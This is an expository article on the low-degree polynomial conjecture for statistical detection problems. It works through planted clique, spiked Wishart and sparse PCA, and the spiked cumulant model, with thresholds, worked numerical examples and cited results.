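Spectral methods are often the best known polynomial-time algorithms, so a conjecture about all polynomial-time algorithms must include polynomials of high enough degree to approximate them. A short calculation gives the required degree.

Suppose the test uses a symmetric n × n matrix M. Under Q, all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and under P, one of them equals 1 + e. The trace of M^p, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of the p-th powers of the eigenvalues of M. For even p, this is at most n under Q and at least (1+e)^p under P. The trace therefore distinguishes the two cases once (1+e)^p exceeds n, which means

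p > log n / log(1+e).

The trace of M^p is also a sum of products of p entries of M, so it is a polynomial of degree p in those entries. If each entry is itself a polynomial of degree d in the data, the trace has degree pd.

For n = 1,000,000, the smallest even power that works is 20 when e = 1, 146 when e = 0.1 and 1,390 when e = 0.01. A planted clique of 1,500 vertices makes the largest eigenvalue about 1.083 times its noise value, so the smallest even power that works is about 174.

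For any fixed e, the degree is a constant multiple of log n. The constant grows as e shrinks, but (log n)^(1+c) exceeds any constant multiple of log n once n is large enough. A bounded advantage at degree (log n)^(1+c) is therefore evidence against spectral methods with any fixed e.

A polynomial of degree 174 in the entries of such a matrix has far too many terms to add up one by one, but a computer can find the trace by repeated matrix multiplication. Power iteration, which is faster still, starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by M. Each multiplication scales the part of the vector along the leading eigenvector by a factor of 1 + e and every other part by at most 1. The leading part starts with about 1/√n of the vector's length, so it is as long as the rest after at most about log n / (2 log(1+e)) multiplications, or 73 when e = 0.1. This is how polynomials of logarithmic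 degree can represent polynomial-time algorithms, even though evaluating them term by term would take quasi-polynomial time.

In many examples, the logarithm is unnecessary. Kunisky and colleagues observed that, at any degree that grows with n, however slowly, the advantage often stays bounded throughout the hard regime and diverges outside it. They proposed a sharper informal conjecture based on this observation.

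The trace argument fails if e shrinks like a power of 1/n, because p must then grow like a power of n. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) constructs two distributions of random matrices with such a small difference. The largest eigenvalue distinguishes them, although the advantage goes to zero for degrees up to about n^(1/3). The entries of the null matrices are dependent, so this example does not contradict Hopkins's conjecture.

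### Longer running times

Hopkins also proposed a wider form, in which polynomials of degree D are a proxy for all algorithms that run in time about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. In the version stated by Buhai and colleagues, whenever Adv_D stays bounded for a degree D, no algorithm running in time n^(D/polylog(n)) achieves strong detection once constant noise is added to the data, where polylog(n) is some fixed power of log n. They disproved this form in May 2025 with a problem that has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm.

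The correspondence comes from counting terms, since a polynomial of degree D in n variables has about n^D of them. The logarithmic factors are needed because some polynomials can be evaluated much faster than their number of terms suggests. For example, exhaustive search for a clique of 40 vertices takes time about n^40 but corresponds to a polynomial of degree 780. The degree is about 20 times the exponent, and 20 is roughly log₂ n when n is a million.

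At realistic sizes, this slack can be enormous. For n = 1,000,000 and D = 1,000, n^D is 10^6000, but dividing D by (log₂ n)² reduces this to about 10^15, which is within reach of a large computer. The wider form therefore describes growth rates and does not predict the running time for a particular data set.

Spectral methods with longer running times raise a further difficulty. In time of about exp(n^δ), for a constant δ between 0 and 1, an algorithm can build a matrix with about exp(n^δ) rows. The trace argument then needs a power of about n^δ, the logarithm of the matrix's size. If every entry also has degree n^δ, the trace has degree about n^(2δ), but this running time corresponds to a degree of only n^δ in the wider conjecture.

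Kunisky and colleagues still consider n^δ the right degree, because it fits the known results for tensor PCA and sparse PCA. In tensor PCA the signal is a direction hidden in an array with three or more indices, and in sparse PCA the hidden direction has few non-zero coordinates. Some spectral methods for tensor PCA have matrix entries of constant degree and perform as well as the best algorithms believed possible in that time. Their traces have degree about n^δ, as the wider form predicts.

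### Coordinate degree

Hopkins's thesis uses a slightly different measure, called coordinate degree. A function has coordinate degree at most D if it is a sum of functions, polynomial or not, that each depend on at most D entries of the data. For example, the sum of the fourth powers of all the entries has degree 4 but coordinate degree 1.

The two measures agree for entries of ±1, because the square of each entry is 1 and higher powers add nothing. They can differ for real-valued data. For example, let every entry be an independent standard Gaussian under Q, and let every entry under P be independently 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The first five moments agree, so every polynomial of degree at most 5 has the same mean under both distributions. But a function that checks whether a single entry is one of these three values distinguishes P from Q almost perfectly.

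Coordinate degree covers algorithms that first apply a complicated function to each entry. A bounded advantage for coordinate degree is a stronger result than one for ordinary degree, but often harder to prove. In 2019, Kunisky and colleagues knew of no natural problem where the difference mattered, and they used ordinary degree.

### Why only exceptions could test the conjecture

Proving the conjecture would have shown that P ≠ NP, for the same reason that proving planted clique hard would. The noisy planted clique problem with k = n^0.4 and a noise rate of 0.2 meets all the conditions, so the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection for it.

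But if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could check whether some group of k vertices has at least three quarters of its possible edges. The hidden group has about 90% of them, while every group of k vertices in a random graph has close to half.

The same argument applies to any weaker version of the conjecture that still covers this problem. Buhai and colleagues note that a proof seemed out of reach even under the standard assumptions of complexity theory.

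Disproving the conjecture took only one counterexample: two distributions that meet the conditions, a bound on the advantage, and a fast test that works despite the noise. Researchers could therefore test the conjecture only by looking for counterexamples, and they took their failure to find any as evidence for it. That evidence became much weaker when Buhai and colleagues, and then Songtao Mao, found some.

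### How a hardness argument uses the conjecture

The noisy planted clique problem also shows how researchers use the conjecture to argue that a problem is hard. The argument has six steps:

1. Define the distributions. Under Q, every pair of vertices has an edge with probability 0.5. Under P, this probability is 0.9 within a hidden group of k = n^0.4 vertices, or about 251 in a graph of a million, and 0.5 elsewhere.
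2. Show that detection is possible with unlimited computation. Searching all groups of k vertices for one with at least three quarters of its edges achieves strong detection.
3. Check the conditions. The null entries are independent, and the random position of the group makes P invariant under relabelling. P is also exactly what resampling at rate 0.2 makes of a planted clique, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.
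4. Bound the advantage before the noise. For cliques of size n^0.4, the planted clique calculation shows that the advantage goes to zero for every degree that grows more slowly than (log n / log log n)². This includes (log n)^1.5, which meets the conjecture's requirement with c = 0.5.
5. Apply the conjecture. It implies that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection.
6. Look for an algorithm that works just outside the predicted hard regime. As with an ordinary planted clique, counting edges achieves strong detection when k ≫ √n.

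The bound in step 4 holds for k = n^(1/2−δ) with any fixed δ > 0, so together the steps put the computational threshold at about √n.

Every step except the fifth is a proof. Before the general conjecture was disproved, papers could present the fifth as a deduction from a stated assumption. It is now a prediction, and its reliability depends on how closely the problem resembles those where low-degree polynomials match the best known algorithms.

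## What does it predict when the signal is a direction of extra variance?

In planted clique, the signal is hidden in a graph. Many other data sets consist of samples, such as patients with thousands of measurements each. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to explore such data by finding the directions in which the samples vary most. Biologists use it to find groups of genes that work together, and economists use it to extract broad trends from many indicators.

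The spiked Wishart model is the standard test case for PCA. The noise has the same variance in every direction, and the signal adds variance along one hidden direction, called the spike. When the spike involves all coordinates about equally, the low-degree calculation predicts a sharp threshold at exactly the point where PCA starts to work. When the spike involves only a few coordinates, the calculation predicts a gradual trade-off between signal strength and running time.

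### The model

The data are n samples, each a list of d numbers. Under Q, all nd numbers are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Under P, there is a random vector x of length 1, the spike, and each sample is

y = z + √β · g · x,

where z is pure noise as under Q and g is one more standard Gaussian, drawn afresh for each sample. The samples have variance 1 + β along x and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. Their covariance matrix is the identity plus β times the matrix xxᵀ.

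A spike is dense if its coordinates all have similar sizes, for example if each is 1/√d or −1/√d with a random sign. With d = 1,000 and β = 0.5, such a spike raises the variance of each single measurement by only 0.0005. The useful measure of signal strength combines β with the amount of data:

λ = β√(n/d), so that λ² = β²n/d.

### The norm of the likelihood ratio

For a known spike x, the probability density of a sample y under P, divided by its density under Q, is

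(1+β)^(−1/2) · exp(β(x·y)² / (2(1+β))),

where x·y is the component of y along x. This ratio is large when the sample lies unusually far out along x. The samples are independent, so the ratio for the whole data set is a product of n such factors, and L is the average of this product over the random spike.

Squaring L gives an average over two independent spikes, x and x′. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, work out this average in three steps:

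1. Multiplying by the ratio for x turns an average under Q into an average over samples with spike x. It remains to average the ratio for x′ over those samples.
2. For a sample with spike x, the component x′·y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + βr², where r = x·x′ is the overlap of the two spikes.
3. For a Gaussian u with mean 0 and variance s², the average of exp(tu²) is (1 − 2ts²)^(−1/2), provided 2ts² is below 1. Here t = β/(2(1+β)) and s² = 1 + βr². The factors of 1 + β cancel, and each sample contributes (1 − β²r²)^(−1/2).

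The result is

‖L‖² = average of (1 − β²r²)^(−n/2) over two independent spikes.

As with planted clique, the norm depends only on the overlap r between two independent copies of the signal. For a dense spike with random signs, r is an average of d random signs, so its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.03 when d = 1,000. If we write r = h/√d, then h is close to a standard Gaussian, and (1 − β²r²)^(−n/2) is close to exp(λ²h²/2). When λ is below 1, the Gaussian density exp(−h²/2) shrinks faster than this exponential grows, so the exponential has a finite average over h, equal to (1−λ²)^(−1/2). When λ is 1 or more, the average is infinite.

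This approximation holds only for small overlaps. Two spikes are extremely unlikely to be nearly identical, but when they are, (1 − β²r²)^(−n/2) is enormous. Limiting the degree removes this difficulty.

### The low-degree part

The function (1 − β²r²)^(−n/2) has a power series in r², which begins 1 + (n/2)β²r². Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, proved that restricting L to polynomials of degree D simply cuts this series off after the power r^D. For a dense spike and a fixed even D, as n and d grow in proportion, the squared norm tends to

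Adv_D² + 1 = 1 + λ²/2 + 3λ⁴/8 + 5λ⁶/16 + … , up to the term in λ^D.

Székely, Bardone and colleagues give a short proof for spikes with random signs or Gaussian coordinates in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (2023). The coefficient of λ^(2m) is C(2m, m)/4^m, and the full series sums to (1−λ²)^(−1/2) when λ is below 1 and diverges otherwise.

The first terms correspond to simple tests. The term λ²/2 comes from the sum of the squares of all nd entries. The spike raises this sum by nβ on average. The sum's standard deviation under Q is √(2nd), so the shift is λ/√2 standard deviations.

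One third of the term 3λ⁴/8 comes from products of two squared entries, which mostly repeat that information. The rest comes from correlations between coordinates. In a single sample, y_i·y_j has mean βx_i·x_j, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages to zero over the random spike. But for a given spike, this mean has the same sign in every sample, so multiplying y_i·y_j from one sample by y_i·y_j from another gives a quantity with positive mean, β²/d².

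Below the threshold, higher degrees add very little to the squared norm. For λ² = 0.5, the limiting squared norm is 1.40 at degree 8 and 1.41 with no cap on the degree. Above the threshold, it keeps growing with the degree. For λ² = 2, it is 10.4 at degree 8 and about 385 at degree 20.

The conjecture requires a degree that grows with the size of the problem. Bandeira and colleagues cover this case for spikes with independent, light-tailed coordinates. The norm stays bounded for every degree that grows more slowly than d/log d if λ is below 1, and diverges for every growing degree if λ is above 1.

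Their proof of the first part treats small and large overlaps separately. For small overlaps, it follows the Gaussian calculation above. For overlaps larger than a fixed constant, the truncated series is at most about n^D, while the probability of such an overlap is exponentially small in d. The product goes to zero if D·log n is much smaller than d.

### The eigenvalue threshold

PCA computes the sample covariance matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of y_i·y_j over the samples. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the largest variance of the samples in any direction. In high dimensions this is well above 1 even for pure noise, because the samples always vary more in some directions by chance. If d/n tends to a constant γ, the largest eigenvalue under Q tends to (1+√γ)².

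In 2005, Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found that, for complex-valued data, a spike changes the limit of the largest eigenvalue only if its strength β is above √γ. Baik and Jack Silverstein extended the result to real-valued data in 2006. If β is above √γ, the largest eigenvalue tends to (1+β)(1+γ/β), which is higher than the limit for pure noise, and the matching eigenvector points partly along the spike. If β is at most √γ, the eigenvector is almost perpendicular to the spike.

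β > √γ is equivalent to λ > 1, so the eigenvalue and low-degree thresholds are the same. The table shows both for d = 1,000 and β = 0.5, using the limiting formulas.

| Samples n | λ² | Largest eigenvalue, noise only | Largest eigenvalue, with spike | Limit of Adv_D² + 1 as D grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 1.41 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | infinite |
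| 8,000 | 2 | 1.83 | 1.88 | infinite |
| 16,000 | 4 | 1.56 | 1.69 | infinite |

PCA therefore needs about d/β² samples, which is 4,000 here. With only 1,000 samples, noise alone produces a direction with an apparent variance of 4, so the spike, whose true variance is 1.5, doesn't stand out. By the trace argument, polynomials of logarithmic degree can approximate the eigenvalue test once λ is above 1.

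### When a dense spike leaves no gap

A low-degree bound is evidence of a gap only if a slower test could succeed. For many dense spikes, no such test exists. Perry and colleagues proved that if the coordinates are ±1/√d, β is positive and λ is below 1, no test achieves strong detection, however long it runs. The same holds for a spike in a uniformly random direction. In these cases, λ = 1 is both the statistical and the computational threshold.

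For β up to about 0.7, the norm formula gives this result directly. For larger β, pairs of nearly identical spikes make the norm diverge even though detection is impossible. Perry and colleagues solve this by conditioning, as in the examples with rare events. They discard the unlikely data sets in which the sample variance along the true spike is far from 1 + β, and show that the norm then stays bounded.

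Weak detection is still possible below the threshold. With 2,000 samples, d = 1,000 and β = 0.5, the spike shifts the sum of squares by half a standard deviation, and a test based on this sum has total error of about 0.80. The second-moment bound implies that no test can have total error below about 0.68 in the limit.

A gap opens when the spike has enough structure for exhaustive search to exploit. Suppose that there are c^d possible spikes, and that the test computes the sample variance along each one. The true spike has a sample variance of about 1 + β. In pure noise, a given direction reaches that value with probability of at most exp(−n(β − ln(1+β))/2). The search therefore succeeds if c^d times this probability goes to zero, which means

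n/d > 2 ln c / (β − ln(1+β)).

For β = 0.5 and spikes with coordinates ±1/√d, c is 2 and the search needs 14.7 samples per dimension, more than the 4 that PCA needs. If only 1% of the coordinates are non-zero, there are far fewer possible spikes, and the search needs only 1.33 samples per dimension. The low-degree bound still applies to these spikes, as long as the fraction of non-zero coordinates stays fixed while d grows. So between 1.33 and 4 samples per dimension, detection is possible but predicted to be hard, though this gap is only a constant factor in the number of samples.

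### Sparse spikes

The gap becomes much wider when the share of non-zero coordinates shrinks as d grows. This setting is called sparse PCA, and its spike has k non-zero coordinates, each equal to ±1/√k. Sparse spikes are useful in practice because they involve only a few of the measured variables.

If the spike is sparse enough, it is easy to detect even when λ is below 1. Each coordinate where the spike is non-zero has variance 1 + β/k, while a coordinate's sample variance fluctuates by about √(2/n). Take d = 1,000,000, n = 2,000,000 and β = 0.5, so that λ² = 0.5. A spike with k = 50 non-zero coordinates raises their variances by 0.01, which is ten standard deviations. The largest of a million noise fluctuations is about five standard deviations, so a test based on the largest sample variance succeeds. With k = 2,000, the increase is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small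 for this test to detect. The test works for k up to about √(d/log d) when λ is a constant, and a refined version reaches the order of √d.

For larger k, the best known algorithms are slower. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) analyses a search that guesses only part of the spike. For every vector v with exactly m non-zero coordinates, each 1 or −1, the search computes the average of (v·y)² over the samples y. This average is about m for each v if the data are pure noise, and about m(1 + βm/k) if v matches m coordinates of the spike with the right signs.

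The search tries at most (2d)^m vectors, so the largest relative fluctuation it meets in pure noise is of order √(m·log d/n). The spike stands out if βm/k is larger than this, which requires

m > constant × (k²/(β²n)) · log d.

The running time is about d^m. Since β²n = λ²d, the running time is exp(k²/d) up to logarithmic factors when λ is a constant below 1. Setting m = 1 gives the test for single coordinates with large variance, and setting m = k gives exhaustive search over complete spikes.

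The table compares the searches for the same d, n and β, using k²/(β²n) as the value of m.

| Non-zero coordinates k | m = k²/(β²n) | Vectors in the partial search | Vectors in the exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | 10^46 | 10^6,900 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10^885 | 10^27,300 |

These numbers leave out the constant and the logarithm, which together multiply m by about 345 here in the theorem of Ding and colleagues. That would cancel the saving at this size, so the advantage of the partial search is in how it scales as d increases.

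The low-degree calculation gives the same exponent. Ding and colleagues prove that for any fixed λ below 1, the norm stays bounded if the degree is at most a small constant times k²/d. Polynomials of degree o(k²/d) therefore do not strongly separate P from Q, and the wider form of the conjecture then implies that no algorithm is much faster than the partial search. The norm diverges if the degree is a large enough multiple of k²/d.

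Two independent spikes share k²/d non-zero coordinates on average. Each shared coordinate adds 1/k or −1/k to the overlap r. The variance of r is then 1/d, the same as for dense spikes, so low powers of r have nearly the same averages in both cases. When the power is larger than about k²/d, the average begins to be dominated by rare pairs of spikes that share many more coordinates than usual.

This effect already appears at degree 4, where sparsity adds λ⁴d/(8k²) to the dense term 3λ⁴/8. The added term comes from the squared deviations of the single-coordinate variances. With d = 1,000,000, it is 50λ⁴ for k = 50, where the simple test succeeds, and 0.03λ⁴ for k = 2,000, where the test fails.

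When λ shrinks as d grows, fast methods stop working at k ≈ λ√d, and even exhaustive search stops working at k ≈ λ²d. The hard regime lies between these two boundaries, so it can include very sparse spikes. For example, in a million dimensions with k = 32, exhaustive search needs λ above about 0.006 and fast methods need λ above about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wein gives the same boundaries for recovering the spike exactly.

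A closely related clustering problem has the same thresholds. Löffler, Wein and Bandeira (2020), in *Computationally efficient sparse clustering*, study samples from two clusters centred at θ and −θ, where θ is a sparse vector. The extra variance along θ equals the squared length of θ, which corresponds to β. The low-degree bound again holds when λ is below 1 and k²/(β²n) grows faster than a logarithm.

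### Sharp thresholds and smooth trade-offs

The two kinds of spike lead to different predictions about how much extra computing time helps. For the spike with 1% non-zero coordinates, the low-degree bound holds up to degrees just below d/log d at every λ below 1. The wider form of the conjecture then predicts that detection takes time nearly exp(d). This predicted time stays the same as the number of samples rises from 1.33 per dimension towards 4, but just above 4, PCA solves the problem in polynomial time.

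For sparse spikes with k = d^a, where a is between 1/2 and 1, the predicted running time is about exp(d^(2a−1)). The exponent 2a − 1 rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the time increases gradually as the spike gets denser. More samples reduce the computation, because the size of the partial search is proportional to k²/(β²n). With k = 10,000, d = 1,000,000 and β = 0.5, raising n from two million to three million reduces k²/(β²n) from 200 to 133. Once n passes four million, λ is above 1 and PCA works, so the predicted time falls gradually as n approaches that threshold and then drops sharply.

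The difference comes from the overlaps. For a dense spike, the powers of r that matter behave like powers of a Gaussian up to degrees close to d, so no intermediate degree is special. But for a sparse spike, they do so only up to degree k²/d, which can be anywhere between 1 and d.

Other planted problems fall into the same two groups. Ding and colleagues list tensor PCA among the problems with a smooth trade-off. Community detection has a sharp change at the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

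### Negative spikes

The parameter β can also be negative, down to −1. The samples then vary less along the spike than in other directions, and the natural test uses the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. This test works when λ² = β²n/d is above 1, the same condition as for positive spikes. The low-degree norm depends on β only through β², so the predicted computational threshold is the same for both signs.

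The statistical threshold does depend on the sign of β, so a dense negative spike can have a gap where a positive one has none. For spikes with coordinates ±1/√d, Perry and colleagues show that exhaustive search needs fewer samples than the eigenvalue test when β is below about −0.84. By the same condition as before, the search needs about 384 samples for β = −0.99 and d = 1,000, while the eigenvalue test needs about 1,020.

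Bandeira and colleagues used this gap to study a problem with no planted signal. Let W be a symmetric d × d matrix of Gaussian noise, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is about 2. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, from the physics of disordered magnets, is to find the largest value of vᵀWv over all vectors v with coordinates ±1/√d. This maximum is about 1.526. In 2018, Andrea Montanari gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds vectors whose values of vᵀWv are arbitrarily close to the maximum, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. Finding such vectors doesn't prove an upper bound on the maximum. The largest eigenvalue gives an upper bound of about 2, and Bandeira and colleagues asked whether a fast algorithm can certify a lower one.

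Such an algorithm would also detect negative spikes. To use it this way, one takes slightly fewer samples than dimensions and builds a matrix with the eigenvalues of a noise matrix, assigning the largest ones to directions perpendicular to all the samples. If the samples are pure noise, the result is an ordinary noise matrix, and the algorithm certifies a bound below 2. If the samples have a spike with β close to −1, the spike is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so the vector v = x gives a value close to 2 and no valid bound can be lower than that value. But when n < d and β is above −1, λ is below 1, where the low-degree calculation predicts that detection is hard. It therefore also predicts that no polynomial-time algorithm certifies a bound below 2 by any fixed amount.

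### Where the model falls outside the formal conjecture

The spiked Wishart model has a product null, but it doesn't meet all the conditions in Hopkins's statement, because it is invariant only under relabelling samples and coordinates separately. Even if the statement were true, it would not cover the calculations here, which bound ordinary degree rather than coordinate degree. Bandeira and colleagues therefore state a separate conjecture for this model, and their hardness results depend on it.

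The model meets the noise condition in the Gaussian form that Holmgren and Wein proposed. Adding noise at level δ reduces the spike's strength from β to (1−δ)β, so each model is a noisy version of one with a slightly stronger spike.

This argument fails only at β = −1, where every sample is exactly perpendicular to the spike. Any added noise destroys this relation. Without added noise, exhaustive search succeeds for spikes with coordinates ±1/√d at any fixed ratio of samples to dimensions, because in pure noise no possible spike is exactly perpendicular to even one sample.

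## What does it predict when the signal shows only in higher-order correlations?

PCA can detect a spike because the samples vary more along it than in other directions. But data can have the same variance in every direction and contain a hidden signal, for example if the samples form two clusters along one direction instead of a bell curve. Averages of products of two measurements then match those of pure noise, and the signal appears only in products of three or more. In the standard model of this kind, exhaustive search needs a number of samples proportional to the dimension d, but the low-degree calculation predicts that fast algorithms need about d².

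### Cumulants

The cumulants of a random vector y are the coefficients of a power series in the vector ξ, obtained by expanding the logarithm of the average of exp(ξ·y). The first-order cumulants are the means of the coordinates, and the second-order cumulants are their covariances. For a Gaussian, the logarithm is quadratic in ξ, so every cumulant of order three or more is zero. These higher-order cumulants therefore measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

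For a single variable g with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant κ₄ is the average of g⁴ minus 3, which makes it 0 for a standard Gaussian. A random sign, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, has κ₄ = −2, the lowest possible value. A uniform variable has κ₄ = −1.2, and a variable with heavier tails than a Gaussian usually has a positive κ₄. Cumulants add when independent variables are added, and multiplying a variable by a constant a multiplies its fourth cumulant by a⁴.

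### The spiked cumulant model

Székely and colleagues studied a model that starts out like the spiked Wishart model. Each sample begins as z + √β·g·x, where the spike x is dense and its entries have random signs. Unlike in the Wishart model, the latent variable g has a symmetric non-Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and light tails. For example, g can be a random sign.

At this stage the variance along x is still 1 + β, so PCA could find the spike. The model therefore whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Here that means dividing each sample's component along x by √(1+β). The component then equals

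√(1/(1+β)) · (standard Gaussian) + √(β/(1+β)) · g,

and the rest of the sample is pure noise. Since the squares of the two weights add up to 1, β no longer measures the strength of the signal against the noise. It sets how much of the component comes from g.

With a random sign and β = 10, the weights are 0.30 on the noise and 0.95 on the sign. Along the spike, the samples form two clusters centred at 0.95 and −0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. The fourth cumulant in this direction is (10/11)² × (−2) = −1.65, so the average fourth power is 1.35, compared with 3 for pure noise. The mean and variance are the same as for pure noise.

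The signal in any four coordinates i, j, k and l is tiny. Their fourth cumulant is −1.65·x_i·x_j·x_k·x_l, which has size 1.65/d², or 1.65 millionths when d = 1,000.

Whitening is a standard first step in independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for the directions in which data are least Gaussian.

### Detection with unlimited computation

The norm of the likelihood ratio again depends only on the overlap r between two independent spikes. If the spikes agree in j of their d coordinates, then r = 2j/d − 1. Székely and colleagues proved that

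‖L‖² = sum over j from 0 to d of C(d, j)/2^d · f(2j/d − 1)^n,

where f(r) is the average, over two independent copies g and g′ of the latent variable, of

(1+β)/√((1+β)² − β²r²) · exp[(g² + g′²)/2 − (1+β)((1+β)(g² + g′²) − 2βr·g·g′) / (2(1+β)² − 2β²r²)].

The proof averages over the noise first. The components perpendicular to both spikes drop out, leaving a two-dimensional Gaussian integral that depends only on r, g and g′. As in the Wishart model, each sample contributes the same factor.

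If g is a random sign, there are only four combinations of g and g′ to average over, and the formula simplifies. With t = βr/(1+β),

f = (1 − t²)^(−1/2) · [exp(t/(1+t)) + exp(−t/(1−t))] / 2 = 1 + t⁴/6 + …

The series has no t² term because whitening has removed the signal from the covariance.

Székely and colleagues show that f(r) is at most 1 + C·r², for some constant C, for every latent variable the model allows. Since r² is about 1/d on average, the squared norm is at most a constant times a geometric series with a ratio proportional to n/d. The norm therefore stays bounded when n grows more slowly than d, and the second-moment argument then rules out strong detection.

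When n is proportional to d, pairs of identical spikes can make the norm diverge. For random signs, two spikes are identical with probability 2^(−d), and such a pair contributes f(1)^n. At β = 10, f(1) is 1.93, so this contribution diverges once n exceeds about 1.05d. Numerical calculations by Székely and colleagues suggest that the norm stays bounded until identical spikes make it diverge.

Rare events alone can make the norm diverge, as in the example of the occasional complete graph, so a diverging norm does not show that detection is possible. Székely and colleagues therefore also ran an exhaustive search in small dimensions, which tried every possible spike and returned the one that made the data most likely. Its success rate rose steeply once n passed about d.

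Such a search also works in high dimensions. The likelihood ratio for a fixed candidate spike averages 1 under Q, so it exceeds e^s with probability at most e^(−s). There are 2^d candidates, so in pure noise it is unlikely that any of their ratios exceeds e^s if s is slightly larger than d·ln 2, or about 0.69d. Under P, the logarithm of the ratio for the true spike grows by about 0.51 per sample when g is a random sign and β = 10. The search therefore achieves strong detection once n is above about 1.4d.

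### The low-degree threshold

Typical overlaps give the first hint of a much higher computational threshold. Two independent spikes usually have r of about 1/√d, so f(r)^n is about exp(n·t⁴/6), with an exponent of order n/d². Typical pairs therefore contribute almost nothing until n reaches the order of d². Below that, only very rare pairs with a large overlap can make the norm diverge. As in the Wishart model, limiting the degree to D cuts off the power series of f(r)^n after r^D, which greatly reduces the effect of these rare pairs.

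Székely and colleagues prove the threshold by counting terms. The Hermite expansion has one term for every way of assigning a degree to each entry of the data. The mean of a term under P is zero unless it meets two conditions:

- Every sample in the term has a total degree of at least 4. Lower degrees average to zero because the mean and covariance match those of noise and g is symmetric.
- Every coordinate has an even total degree, because the signs of the spike's coordinates are random.

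A term of degree m therefore involves at most m/4 samples and m/2 coordinates. Ignoring constants that depend only on m, there are at most n^(m/4) · d^(m/2) such terms. Each has a mean of order d^(−m/2), because every factor contributes one spike coordinate of size 1/√d. Summing the squared means gives (n/d²)^(m/4).

With the remaining factors included, the upper bound is

Adv_D² + 1 ≤ 1 + sum over m from 1 to D of (Λ²β/(1+β))^m · m^(4m) · (n/d²)^(m/4),

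where Λ depends on the latent variable and equals 1 for a random sign. Take D to be (log n)^(1+ε), as the conjecture requires, and n = d^θ. The factor m⁴ is then at most a power of log n, while (n/d²)^(1/4) shrinks like a power of 1/d if θ is below 2. The whole sum goes to zero, and so does the advantage.

For the lower bound, Székely and colleagues keep only the terms in which every sample involved has degree exactly 4. The resulting bound is

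Adv_D² + 1 ≥ [κ₄²·(β/(1+β))⁴ · n/(d²·⌊D/4⌋)]^⌊D/4⌋,

where ⌊D/4⌋ is D/4 rounded down. It diverges when θ is above 2. For random signs and β = 10, the leading factor κ₄²·(β/(1+β))⁴ · n/d² is about 2.7n/d². Only its scaling is reliable, because the last step of the proof leaves out a constant factor of 1/48. The exact contribution of the degree-4 terms is one eighth of the leading factor, or 0.34n/d².

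The computational threshold is therefore about d² samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (2022), Dudeja and Hsu had already proved bounds that imply the same threshold. For d = 1,000 and β = 10, exhaustive search needs about 1,400 samples, and fast algorithms should need on the order of a million.

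The series for f(r)^n also suggests what happens when n is between d and d². The contribution of degree 4m is roughly (m·n/d²)^m, up to a constant inside the bracket, and it starts to grow with m only when m is of order d²/n. The norm therefore stays bounded up to degrees of about d²/n. The wider form of the conjecture then predicts a running time of about exp(d²/n), so extra samples gradually reduce the computation, as they do for sparse spikes.

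### Whitening and a test that works

Without whitening, a sample could contribute to a term with degree 2 instead of 4, and the same count would give (n/d)^(m/2), the scaling of the Wishart model. For d = 1,000 and β = 10, the eigenvalue formula gives a PCA threshold of d/β² = 10 samples before whitening. Whitening thus raises the number of samples that fast methods need from about ten to about a million, while exhaustive search still needs only a multiple of d.

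A simple test works when n is much larger than d². It uses only the squared length |y|² of each sample y, which has mean d under both distributions but variance 2d under Q and 2d − 1.65 under P when g is a random sign and β = 10. The test averages (|y|² − d)² over the samples, which is a polynomial of degree 4, and outputs "planted" if the average is too low. The average fluctuates by about 2.8d/√n, so the signal shifts it by 0.58√n/d standard deviations. The square of this shift, 0.34n/d², equals the degree-4 contribution to the squared advantage.

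This test is fast but needs many samples, about 73 million for a shift of five standard deviations when d = 1,000. A more efficient approach applies PCA to products of pairs of measurements. There are about d²/2 distinct products, and in the space of these products the spike appears as a direction with unusually low variance, 0.35 instead of 2. If the products behaved like Gaussian noise, the formula for negative Wishart spikes would put the threshold at about 0.73d² samples.

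As in the Wishart model, adding Gaussian noise only reduces β, so the model meets the conjecture's noise condition for every finite β. As β goes to infinity, the two clusters shrink to points, and lattice methods can solve this noise-free version.

### Non-Gaussian component analysis

The spiked cumulant model is an example of non-Gaussian component analysis, where samples follow some distribution A along an unknown direction and are standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) note in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* that, under mild assumptions on A, about d samples suffice for detection with unlimited computation.

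How hard the problem is for fast algorithms depends on how many moments of A, meaning the averages of its powers, match those of a Gaussian. If the first k − 1 moments match and the k-th does not, a term can have a non-zero mean only if every sample that appears in it has degree at least k. The count then gives a threshold of about d^(k/2). This is d for the Wishart model, where k = 2, and d² for the symmetric latent variables above, where k = 4. If the first two moments matched but the third was non-zero, k would be 3 and the threshold would be about d^1.5.

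Mixtures of clusters show how large k can get. According to *Optimal recovery from moments and polynomial-time density estimation for Gaussian location mixtures* (2026), a distribution on c points can match the first 2c − 1 moments of a Gaussian, but not all of the first 2c. This is because the product of (y − a)² over all c points a is a polynomial of degree 2c whose average is zero for the distribution on those points but positive for any Gaussian.

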